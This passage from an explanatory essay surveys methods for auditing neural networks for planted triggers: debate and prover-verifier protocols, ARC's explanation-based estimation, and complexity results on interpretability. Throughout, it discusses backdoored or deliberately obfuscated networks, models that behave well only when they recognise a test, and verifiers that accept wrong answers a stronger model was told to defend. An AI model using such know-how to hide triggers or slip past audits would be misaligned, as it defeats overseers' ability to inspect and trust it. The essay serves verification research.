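An audit for triggers has the same structure. A debater defending a faulty network can divide the possible inputs into ranges and assert that each is free of triggers. The opposing debater wins only if it can find the trigger and state it. If it can't, it loses, even if it has good evidence from the network's internals that a trigger exists somewhere.

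Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023, in which the debaters have limited computing power. As Hammond and Adam-Day summarise the result, it lets a judge verify any polynomial-time computation with a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. An honest debater can always win without excessive computation. The drawback, according to Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), is that the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form a human could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why each piece of the code works, and nobody can write such an argument for a frontier network.

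The later work brings back short debates and changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if she is right. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false, and Alice can't do better, so she earns very little and no longer benefits from an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can match a dishonest Alice using not much more computing power than she has.

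To win, an honest Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim that could come up, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict holds even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed, so that argument is fairly stable. If Alice's argument is correct but unstable, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A corrected version appeared in July 2026.

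The number ρ measures stability, and lower is better. If each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. Suppose Alice defends a clean network with a 100-bit input by repeatedly halving the set of inputs. "No trigger here" is true of a set only if it is true of both halves. Either half can overturn it, so ρ is 2, the worst possible value for a claim with two parts. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With 100 levels this is 1/2^101, or about 4 × 10^-31. In the theorem, the computation Bob needs grows with the square of the precision required to detect a payoff that small, so the method is no better than trying every input. Alice would need an argument that uses the network's structure and has few levels.

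### One prover, without an opponent

Chen and colleagues looked for a way to do without the second debater. They assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements change. They reason that people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every single judgement wouldn't mean much.

Spot checks are enough when the output is robust to small changes in the judgements. Suppose the output would change only if more than 1 per cent of the judgements were different. To defend a false output, the prover must then misreport more than 1 per cent of them. If the verifier picks 300 of the reported judgements at random and asks the human expert the same questions, it will find a misreported one about 95 per cent of the time. The verifier also uses an ordinary interactive proof to check that the reported judgements lead to the claimed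 output.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this more efficient when the verifier controls the machine that runs the prover. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The prover has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adjust its answers to fit together. In the paper's largest experiment, the computation used 2^26 judgements, about 67 million, with a simple image classifier in place of the human. The verifier needed around 76 of them and took an eighth as long as a direct calculation. It saved no time on computations with fewer than about seven million judgements.

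This would suit the rivals' sealed hardware, where the auditor could rewind the target between questions. The guarantee fails if the target can store information that survives the rewinding, but the hardware should prevent that.

A verdict that a network has no triggers isn't robust. If the network misbehaves on one input out of 2^100, changing a single judgement would change the verdict. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can handle all computations that consult a black box. When the output depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check every answer. A claim that a model deceives its users in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations could be robust if the true rate is well below that. But an auditor could test that claim by sampling conversations, without a prover or access to the model's internals.

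### Verifiers that learn and make mistakes

In all of these protocols, people designed the verifier's checks. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues let two networks develop the checks. They rewarded the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answered "yes", even if that was wrong. When the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign, the prover learned to send the sign's coordinates and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no plus sign, the prover sent the most convincing coordinates it could, and the verifier rejected them.

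The order in which the verifier and prover commit to their strategies matters. Anil and colleagues proved that the game reliably leads to complete and sound protocols if the verifier commits first, before it sees the question. If the verifier already knows the question when it commits, it can fix its answer and ignore the prover. If the prover has to commit first, it does best by sending messages that contain no information. The prover in their game sends only one message, so it can show that a plus sign is present but cannot prove that one is absent.

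Hammond and Adam-Day extend such games to many rounds. In theory, this raises their power from NP to PSPACE, and a second prover raises it further. Their verifier learns from examples with known answers. This training usually lowers the average error, but soundness depends on the error against the worst prover the verifier could meet. They also study training against the worst case, but only over the available examples. A verifier for hidden objectives would be trained on models in which somebody had planted one, so it could fail on unfamiliar objectives, just as the lie-detection probes did on unfamiliar lies.

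Zhang and colleagues study what happens when a person carries out the designed checks imperfectly. In one example, they assume that someone who multiplies two matrices directly gets it right 93.8 per cent of the time, and so could accept a false claim up to 6.2 per cent of the time. Running Freivalds' test five times instead lowers that limit to 3.3 per cent, because each test is much easier to do correctly. But an error in any of the five tests can lead the person to reject a true claim, so the guaranteed rate of accepting true claims falls from 93.8 to 91.1 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions about mental effort that nobody has tested on people. If direct multiplication were half as demanding, most of the advantage of using Freivalds' test would disappear.

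Small checks can also be too weak to give useful assurance even when combined. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and an organiser repeatedly checks one at random with 90 per cent accuracy. The organiser would then need more than 300 passed checks to limit the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input.

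They also report simulations in which one language model defends an answer and a weaker one questions it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 67 per cent of the correct first answers unchanged and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6 to 9 per cent of runs, depending on the instructions. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no sign that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger verifier, did better on the same questions, accepting 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37 per cent of its wrong ones. These verifiers chose their own questions and had no prescribed tests like Freivalds',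 so they had to judge for themselves whether an argument held up.

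## Does every network behaviour have an explanation that is cheap to check?

To act as prover, an interpreting model would need an explanation of the network that a weaker verifier could check. An explanation here is a description of a network's structure from which its behaviour follows, whether or not a human can read it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano directs, has made the most developed attempt to find out whether such explanations exist.

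### Shorter proofs through understanding

The strictest explanation would be a mathematical proof, which a simple program can check line by line. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote several proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain figure.

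ARC, which supported the work, describes the trade-off between proof length and tightness of guarantee in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The longest proof runs the network on every possible input and gives the tightest guarantee. For a network that takes four numbers between 0 and 63, this would take about 17 million runs. The shortest proof uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below zero. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure needed fewer steps for a given guarantee. Understanding the network therefore did make the proof shorter, and the checking argument depends on this.

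But the guarantees became weaker as the proofs became shorter. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, even when the interactions don't matter, and these allowances add up. ARC concluded that proofs are unworkable for large networks.

ARC turned instead to heuristic explanations, which give a best guess about a network by assuming it has no structure beyond what somebody has found. People reason this way about the digits of π. The best guess is that a tenth of them are zeros, because nobody has found a reason to expect any other figure, though nobody has proved it. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same small transformer, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees did. But a heuristic estimate can be wrong if somebody has missed a pattern, and in an audit the missed pattern might be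 one the developer planted.

ARC scores such explanations by counting, in bits, the coincidences they leave unexplained. One of its examples is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input settings. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all land heads, or 256 bits. But the circuit consists of two halves joined by an OR gate, and the halves always give opposite outputs, so one of them is always TRUE. Seeing this takes 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates, so the explanation is 23 bits long and leaves nothing unexplained.

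### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC believes that every surprising behaviour of a network has some explanation. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC turned this into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so no two inputs give the same output.

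Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verification algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

1. For every C that has property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
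2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

When n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2^20 (1,048,576) of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10^445. A circuit with none therefore needs an explanation, which is sometimes obvious. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

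The advice string contains the reason, and V is a fixed procedure that decides whether the reason is good enough. This is close to the certificate that an audit for hidden triggers needs. One can turn any circuit that tests whether an input is a trigger into a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged if the input is a trigger and flips them if it is not. The new circuit has property P exactly when there are no triggers. If a verifier accepted every circuit with property P when given suitable advice, and never accepted any other circuit, every network without triggers would have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP.

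ARC avoids that unlikely conclusion by letting V make mistakes. Suppose a 30-bit circuit leaves its first ten bits unchanged and scrambles the other twenty. Only the 1,024 settings of the middle ten bits matter, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of breaking property P, so the circuit has about a 37 per cent chance of having P. When it does have P, there may be no further reason to give, so V has to accept it just because the first ten bits are unchanged. V will then also accept the 63 per cent of such circuits that don't have P.

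This is a serious limitation for the two rivals. If V accepts a network, the network has the kind of structure that makes an absence of triggers unsurprising, but it may still have triggers. The 99 per cent also refers to random circuits, whereas a dishonest developer would choose its network carefully. So even if the conjecture is true, it might not give the rivals a certificate they could rely on. It is mainly useful as a test of ARC's belief that explanations exist.

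The conjecture is hard to settle. ARC expects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. Refuting it would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP, according to *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, whose author is inclined to think it false. The post shows that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which the 99 per cent can be raised arbitrarily close to the highest possible figure, though the computation needed for verification may grow exponentially as the figure rises. Researchers at ARC replied that the stronger version still seemed plausible and that they saw no particular reason to believe the additional assumption.

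Circuits also differ from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a version of the conjecture for very wide neural networks with random weights, which behave much like random functions under certain conditions. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether this version is true.

### Matching random sampling

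*Competing with sampling* sets out a more practical goal that ARC adopted in 2025. An auditor can estimate how often a network triggers a detector for catastrophic outputs by running the network on random inputs and counting. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, an algorithm that is given an explanation of the network can estimate this rate at least as accurately in the same time.

In symbols, M_θ is the network together with the detector, and θ is its weights. It takes a context c and an input x, and the aim is to estimate its average output over random x. For every architecture M there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of θ. For every tolerance ε above zero, G(θ, π, c, ε) must then meet three conditions:

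1. It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), roughly the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random c, is at most ε² times the average variance of M_θ(c, x) over x. This is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it derives the estimate from the network's structure.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs, and its typical error must be at most 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation. If there were no context c, π could simply be the right answer, and G could copy it out. A random context prevents this because there are too many answers to list in π.

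ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that the estimator must never extrapolate from inputs it has examined to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs and outputs 1 on each of the hundred examined, while a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^n unless π contains a reason to expect 1s on other inputs. This rule is useful in an audit because anyone who extrapolated from tests would misjudge a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

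ARC gives an example of how much an explanation could reduce sampling. Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions are all met, each condition holds for one output in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent. The chance of all three is then one in 10^18. Estimating that chance directly would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the chance of each condition separately would take about 3 × 10^6 in total.

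The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If a developer had made them coincide once in a billion outputs, three million samples would almost certainly include no such output, and the estimate would be a billion times too low.

The principle's guarantee is also weak for very rare triggers. If one input in 2^100 is a trigger, an estimator that always outputs zero satisfies the error condition until it is allowed enough time for about 2^100 runs. That matches sampling, but sampling would almost certainly never find a trigger in any feasible number of runs. ARC knows that matching sampling isn't enough, but hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

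Even if that hope is right, the explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person. An auditor would need enough computing power to read the explanation and do about as much computation as many runs of the target. The auditor would not need the target's knowledge, because G follows fixed rules. The sealed hardware in the rivals' agreement could supply the computing power, so an auditor that was weak only in knowledge might be able to check the explanation.

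### Finding the explanation

An auditor can't use an explanation that nobody can find, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle. For every training algorithm T that turns a random seed s into weights θ, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π, with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of the training and build up the explanation as the network develops. If E uses as much compute as T, explaining the network doubles the total compute, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

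On this version, the sceptics are right that somebody has to do work on the scale of the training itself. That person also needs access to the training, because a developer might be able to obfuscate a finished network so that its weights reveal nothing useful. But the optimists are right that whoever trains the network has to do this work only once, and that the user of the explanation can be far less knowledgeable. None of this helps an auditor who receives only the finished weights.

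ARC also doesn't require that G be able to check the explanation. Suppose a developer tries many random sets of weights and keeps one that behaves unusually. E can detect that this happened but may have no short proof of it, so G has to accept the statement without checking it. ARC estimates that a version with verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's time allowance by the number of parameters. For a network with a trillion parameters, 10,000 runs would become 10^16, and ARC doubts that anyone could carry out that many.

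ARC's plan assumes that the person who trains a model wants to know the truth about it. The two rivals can't assume that, since the developer would be running E, the agreed explaining algorithm. Their best option might be a proof of training that also covered E, showing that it had produced π from the actual training run. The other side would then be checking how the explanation was produced instead of the explanation itself, and would still have to trust that E works.

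Whether E can exist depends on how hard explanations are to find. Christiano argued for optimism in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). Once researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a verifier for it, finding one becomes a well-posed search problem. A computer can score each candidate and look for better ones, much as training looks for better weights. If explanations were never larger than the networks they explain, it would be plausible to search for a network and its explanation in parallel. Each time training changed the network slightly, the search would only need to make a similarly small change to the explanation.

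Christiano conceded that explanations can be larger than what they explain. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some regularities in how the grid develops are due to particular patterns of cells, such as gliders, which travel across it. Describing a pattern of 250 cells can take more bits than the rules do, so a search as large as the one that found the rules might not find the pattern.

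But gliders cause a noticeable regularity only if they often form by chance. Anyone who uses as much computing power to look for patterns as the model uses to simulate random cells should therefore find them too. The explanation is longer than the rules, but finding it takes no more computing power than running the model.

This reasoning works for patterns that arise often. A planted trigger may never arise by chance, and an algorithm that finds explanations would have to notice the trigger when it was added during training. Christiano acknowledged that he had neither a strong argument that the search is feasible in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

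### Results on random networks

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. They estimated each network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input.

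Their method, cumulant propagation, summarises a layer's activations with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, dropping the terms that matter least.

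A single neuron shows how a formula can be faster and more accurate than sampling. Suppose the neuron's input is normally distributed with average 0 and variance 1, and the neuron leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), about 0.399. Ten thousand random samples would estimate that average with a typical error of 0.006.

For networks of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, it did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code often takes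 longer to run than sampling.

The result on rare events is closer to what an audit needs. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30 per cent, using as much arithmetic as it would take to draw 5,695 samples. That many samples would miss such an event about 99 times in 100. This is an example of using the weights to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs, although two in a million is still far larger than one in 2^100.

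ARC has extended the approach to several other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match sampling for counting the solutions to random 3-SAT problems and for measuring the region where several random conditions hold at once. ARC's method for permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones still does worse than sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve ARC's estimators for random MLPs.

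None of this tests whether explanations exist. A random network has no structure to explain, so the estimator needs no explanation and π is empty. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC expects that step to be much harder.

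### Results on trained networks

Training can make high-order cumulants important, but cumulant propagation drops them. In 2025 ARC studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second set of weights was trained. The explanation would be a set of tables describing the network's function as a polynomial, which ARC believes it could build up during training. The estimator would then have to sum an infinite series based on those tables. ARC knew how to do this by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate widths.

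Fully trained networks have proved hard to explain, even tiny ones. In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, ARC fully explained a network with ten parameters. With a few calculations on the network's weights, ARC showed that it errs about once in 13,000 lists, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to estimate. For lists of three, ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters.

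The researchers have not managed to explain a 432-parameter network that works on lists of ten. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest entry, and three others calculate how far the latest entry falls short of a running maximum. Most of the other 11 have denser connections and no clear role. The researchers used what they had learned to hand-build a network that does the task with 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But they couldn't derive the 95.3 per cent figure from the trained network's weights as efficiently as they could estimate it by sampling. ARC says it would consider doing so "a major research breakthrough".

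A network with a trillion parameters is about 30 billion times the size of the largest one in the collection that ARC thinks it understands. The difficulty may not grow in proportion to size, since an automated method that worked at 432 parameters might also work on far larger networks, but ARC doesn't yet have that method. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimator needs advice about structure, and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs, and has largely set aside the problem of detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons.

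### Reasons for doubt

ARC bases its belief that explanations exist mostly on the record of mathematics and physics. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment. For instance, if simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, somebody will find out why. In this view, neural networks differ from such experiments only in being more complex.

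The record may be a biased sample, because people tend to study surprises they have some hope of explaining. Training keeps any change to the weights that improves the score, whether or not anyone could explain it, so the results might include a great many small effects with no common reason behind them. An explanation would then have to list the effects one by one. The list might still fit within a π as large as the network, but it might not help anyone estimate the network's behaviour faster than by running it.

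Some calculations may also have no useful explanation. ARC expects that nobody can do better than to treat the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data, as random. This gives a good estimate of the average output, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know whether one particular input, hidden behind such a function, sets off a trigger.

Another problem is that some of a language model's behaviour reflects facts about the world. A network's mathematics can't explain why more people ask for help with homework than for advice about relationships. ARC proposes learning such facts from samples and using mechanistic analysis only for the network. It reasons that training may have shaped the network, unlike the world, to look good to its overseers. The researcher who makes this argument makes an exception for data that somebody may have tampered with. The rivals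 would have to take that exception seriously, because a developer can plant a trigger by adding examples of it to the training data.

ARC's method would estimate how often a network sets off the detector, but even an excellent estimate would miss catastrophic outputs that the detector classifies as harmless. A target more capable than the detector might produce such outputs. ARC regards this as a separate problem from estimation.

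Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable, meaning not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

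## How hard is it to read a finished network when nobody explains it?

ARC wants to build its explanation of a network while the network trains. An auditor who receives only the finished weights has to find an explanation without help or check one that someone else proposes. Complexity theorists have classified how hard both tasks are for several kinds of explanation. Their results concern multilayer perceptrons, which language models contain as components, so anyone who tries to explain a language model neuron by neuron faces the same difficulties.

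### Which inputs settle the output?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. If a rejected author asks why, one possible answer is that the system rejects any paper with more than ten pages and type smaller than 11 point, whatever else it contains. Researchers call this kind of explanation a sufficient reason. More exactly, suppose a network M turns n input bits into one output bit. A set S of input positions is a sufficient reason for M's output on an input x if M gives that same output on every input that matches x at the positions in S.

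A single neuron with three inputs, each 0 or 1, might output 1 when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3. On the input (1, 1, 0) the sum is 3, so the output is 1. The first two inputs are a sufficient reason for that output, because changing the third to 1 only raises the sum. The first input alone is not sufficient, because (1, 0, 0) gives a sum of 2. Neither of the other inputs is sufficient alone, because the sum can't exceed 2 when x₁ is 0.

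This check was easy because each free input has a worst setting, here 0, so an auditor can set all the free inputs to their worst values and do one calculation. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a single neuron is also easy. The auditor ranks the inputs by how strongly they push towards the current output, then fixes them in that order until the remaining inputs can't change the output.

With hidden layers, an input can push the output up through one neuron and down through another, depending on the other inputs, so it may not be possible to tell in advance which setting is the worst one to try. The obvious method is then to run the network on every setting of the free inputs. If a network has 100 input bits and a proposed reason fixes 20 of them, that takes 2^80 runs, or about 1.2 × 10^24.

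Barceló and colleagues proved that checking a sufficient reason for a multilayer network's output is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Checking for hidden triggers is a special case. If M outputs 1 when it misbehaves and 0 otherwise, the empty set is a sufficient reason for the output 0 exactly when M has no trigger.

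Deciding whether some sufficient reason uses at most k inputs is harder still. It is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever comes next?" These are the questions a judge can settle in a debate with one claim and one reply. Σ₂ᵖ includes everything in NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either.

The argument that checking is easier than finding fits decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests, much better than neural networks, where checking is also hard. Anyone can check a proposed sufficient reason for a tree's classification in polynomial time, while finding a smallest one is NP-complete. A weak auditor could therefore confirm an explanation that it might never have found.

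### Which parts produce the output?

An auditor who has the weights can also ask which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, which in this setting are subsets of the network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when the other neurons are switched off.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe, as an example, a small network with two input bits, a and b, and six parts. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts are on.

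- Part 1 copies b.
- Parts 2 and 3 both copy a.
- Parts 4 and 5 are both on when a and b differ.
- Part 6 is always off.

Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals b. Part 1 is therefore a sufficient circuit by itself. Parts 2 and 4 together are also sufficient. For example, if a and b are both 1, part 2 is on and part 4 is off, which gives the correct output of 1.

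The same example shows why small circuits are hard to find. Suppose someone has narrowed the network down to parts 1, 2 and 3. Removing any one of them gives wrong outputs, so the search stops at three parts, even though removing parts 2 and 3 together would keep the outputs correct. To be sure of finding the smallest circuit, one might have to try combinations of parts, and a network with 1,000 neurons has 2^1000 combinations.

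Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish circuits that reproduce a network's output on a given input from circuits that reproduce it on every input. The table combines their results on neurons with Barceló and colleagues' results on inputs.

| What the auditor wants | Checking a proposed answer | Finding an answer |
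|---|---|---|
| At most k inputs that fix one output | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most k input changes that alter one output | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| At most k neurons that reproduce one output | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| At most k neurons that reproduce every output | in coNP | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Neurons that reproduce one output, including one known to be essential | polynomial time | polynomial time |

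The entry "in coNP" follows from the definition, since one input on which the circuit and the network disagree is enough to reject the circuit. This check can't be easy in general unless Σ₂ᵖ is no larger than NP, because if it were easy, the circuit would be its own certificate and finding a circuit would be in NP.

Adolfi and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient method can guarantee even a circuit arbitrarily close to the smallest size. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow.

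### Does the advantage of checking survive?

In four of the five rows, finding an answer is harder than checking one, as the checking argument's first premise requires. But a weak auditor benefits from that gap only if it can carry out the check. In the two rows where the explanation has to hold for many inputs at once, which is the kind of certificate the two rivals want, the check is intractable in the worst case.

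The checks that are feasible to run support much narrower conclusions. An auditor can confirm with one run that a circuit reproduces the target's answer to one prompt, but this reveals little about whether it will do so on other prompts. Other researchers have found circuits that matched a network on one set of test inputs but not on others. Adolfi and colleagues say these "interpretability illusions" arise partly because explaining a network's behavior on all inputs is harder than explaining it on a few known ones.

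The last row of the table describes a kind of circuit that an auditor can find with little computation. The auditor puts the neurons in some order and switches off the first half. If the output stays the same, the auditor switches off half of the rest, and if not, switches half of the removed neurons back on. Repeating this leads to a point where removing one more neuron changes the output. A network of 1,000 neurons needs about ten runs. The result is a working circuit with one neuron known to be essential, though hundreds of the others may be unnecessary. A popular automated method goes through components one at a time and removes each one if the output barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues think this method gets interesting results because it is well suited to finding circuits of this type.

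It is also feasible to explain a network's behaviour on a fixed list of examples. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, look for a set of input features such that examples sharing those features usually receive the same output. They prove that one can find such a set, with no superfluous features, in polynomial time, even for a neural network. The search can remove features one at a time because adding a feature never lowers the average agreement. For a single prediction, adding a feature can lower agreement, and the corresponding search is NP-hard. An auditor could use this method to summarise how a model treats a million recorded prompts, but those prompts would almost certainly not include a planted trigger.

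### Are trained networks the worst case?

All these hardness results concern worst-case networks. Training might produce networks that are much easier to explain, and Barceló and colleagues list this focus as a limitation of their work. Software often solves large NP-complete problems that come up in practice, and the problems in the table's NP-complete rows can be translated into a form that such software accepts. Adolfi and colleagues say that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they judge that the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

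Ignoring unrealistic inputs can make the problem harder, because an auditor then needs a way to recognise realistic ones, usually a second model trained to do so. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that the difficulty of explaining such a pair is dominated by the difficulty of explaining the second model. In the paper's example, a decision tree distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Finding a sufficient reason with no superfluous pixels takes polynomial time for the tree alone, but becomes NP-hard if the explanation has to ignore unrealistic images and the model that recognises them is a neural network. Ignoring unrealistic inputs would also be risky in an audit, because a developer could choose a trigger that no ordinary user would type.

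The best evidence about trained networks comes from attempts to find circuits and prove that they are right. Hadad and colleagues start with a whole network and try to remove each part in turn. They check each removal with a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can output. They accept the removal only if the verifier proves that the reduced network's output stays within a set margin of the original's on three given images and every slightly altered version of them. The verifier treats the two networks as one larger network with a shared input and bounds the difference between their outputs.

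They compared this with the usual approach, which tests each removal on the three images alone. The table gives averages over at least 100 sets of images for each network. A filter is a small pattern detector that a network applies across an image.

| Network's task | Parts in the network | Parts in the proved circuit | Time to find it | Circuits from the usual approach that passed the same check |
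|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 9.5% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Classifying small photographs | 72 filters | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 46.5% |

The usual approach took less than a third of a second on average and found circuits of similar size, but most of those circuits failed on at least one slightly altered image. So an auditor who tests a proposed circuit on a few examples could easily accept a wrong one. The verifier reached an answer on nearly all the networks' circuits even though its task is NP-hard in general, so the worst case doesn't always arise.

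In these experiments, checking a circuit was much faster than finding one. The search makes one check for each part of the network, so finding a circuit in the digit network took 31 checks of about 20 seconds each. Someone who received the finished circuit would need only one check. Checking was therefore roughly 31 times faster than finding for the digit network, and 72 times faster for the photograph network. That difference is useful but tiny compared with the one in factoring. The gap between finding and checking would be wider for an auditor who insisted on the smallest possible circuit.

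The guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods of the chosen images. When Hadad and colleagues widened these neighbourhoods by raising the permitted change to each pixel of the digit images from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew from about 16 of the 31 neurons to about 29. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and a trillion-parameter model has about a hundred million times as many. They acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve.

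### Networks that someone has made unreadable

Training may leave a network easier to read than the worst case, but a developer with something to hide could try to make it harder to read by obfuscating it. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it computes. Suppose two programs of the same length always give the same answer, but one adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time and the other calculates n(n + 1)/2. If somebody rewrote one of them using a method called indistinguishability obfuscation, no reader with a feasible amount of computing power could do noticeably better than guess which program the result came from.

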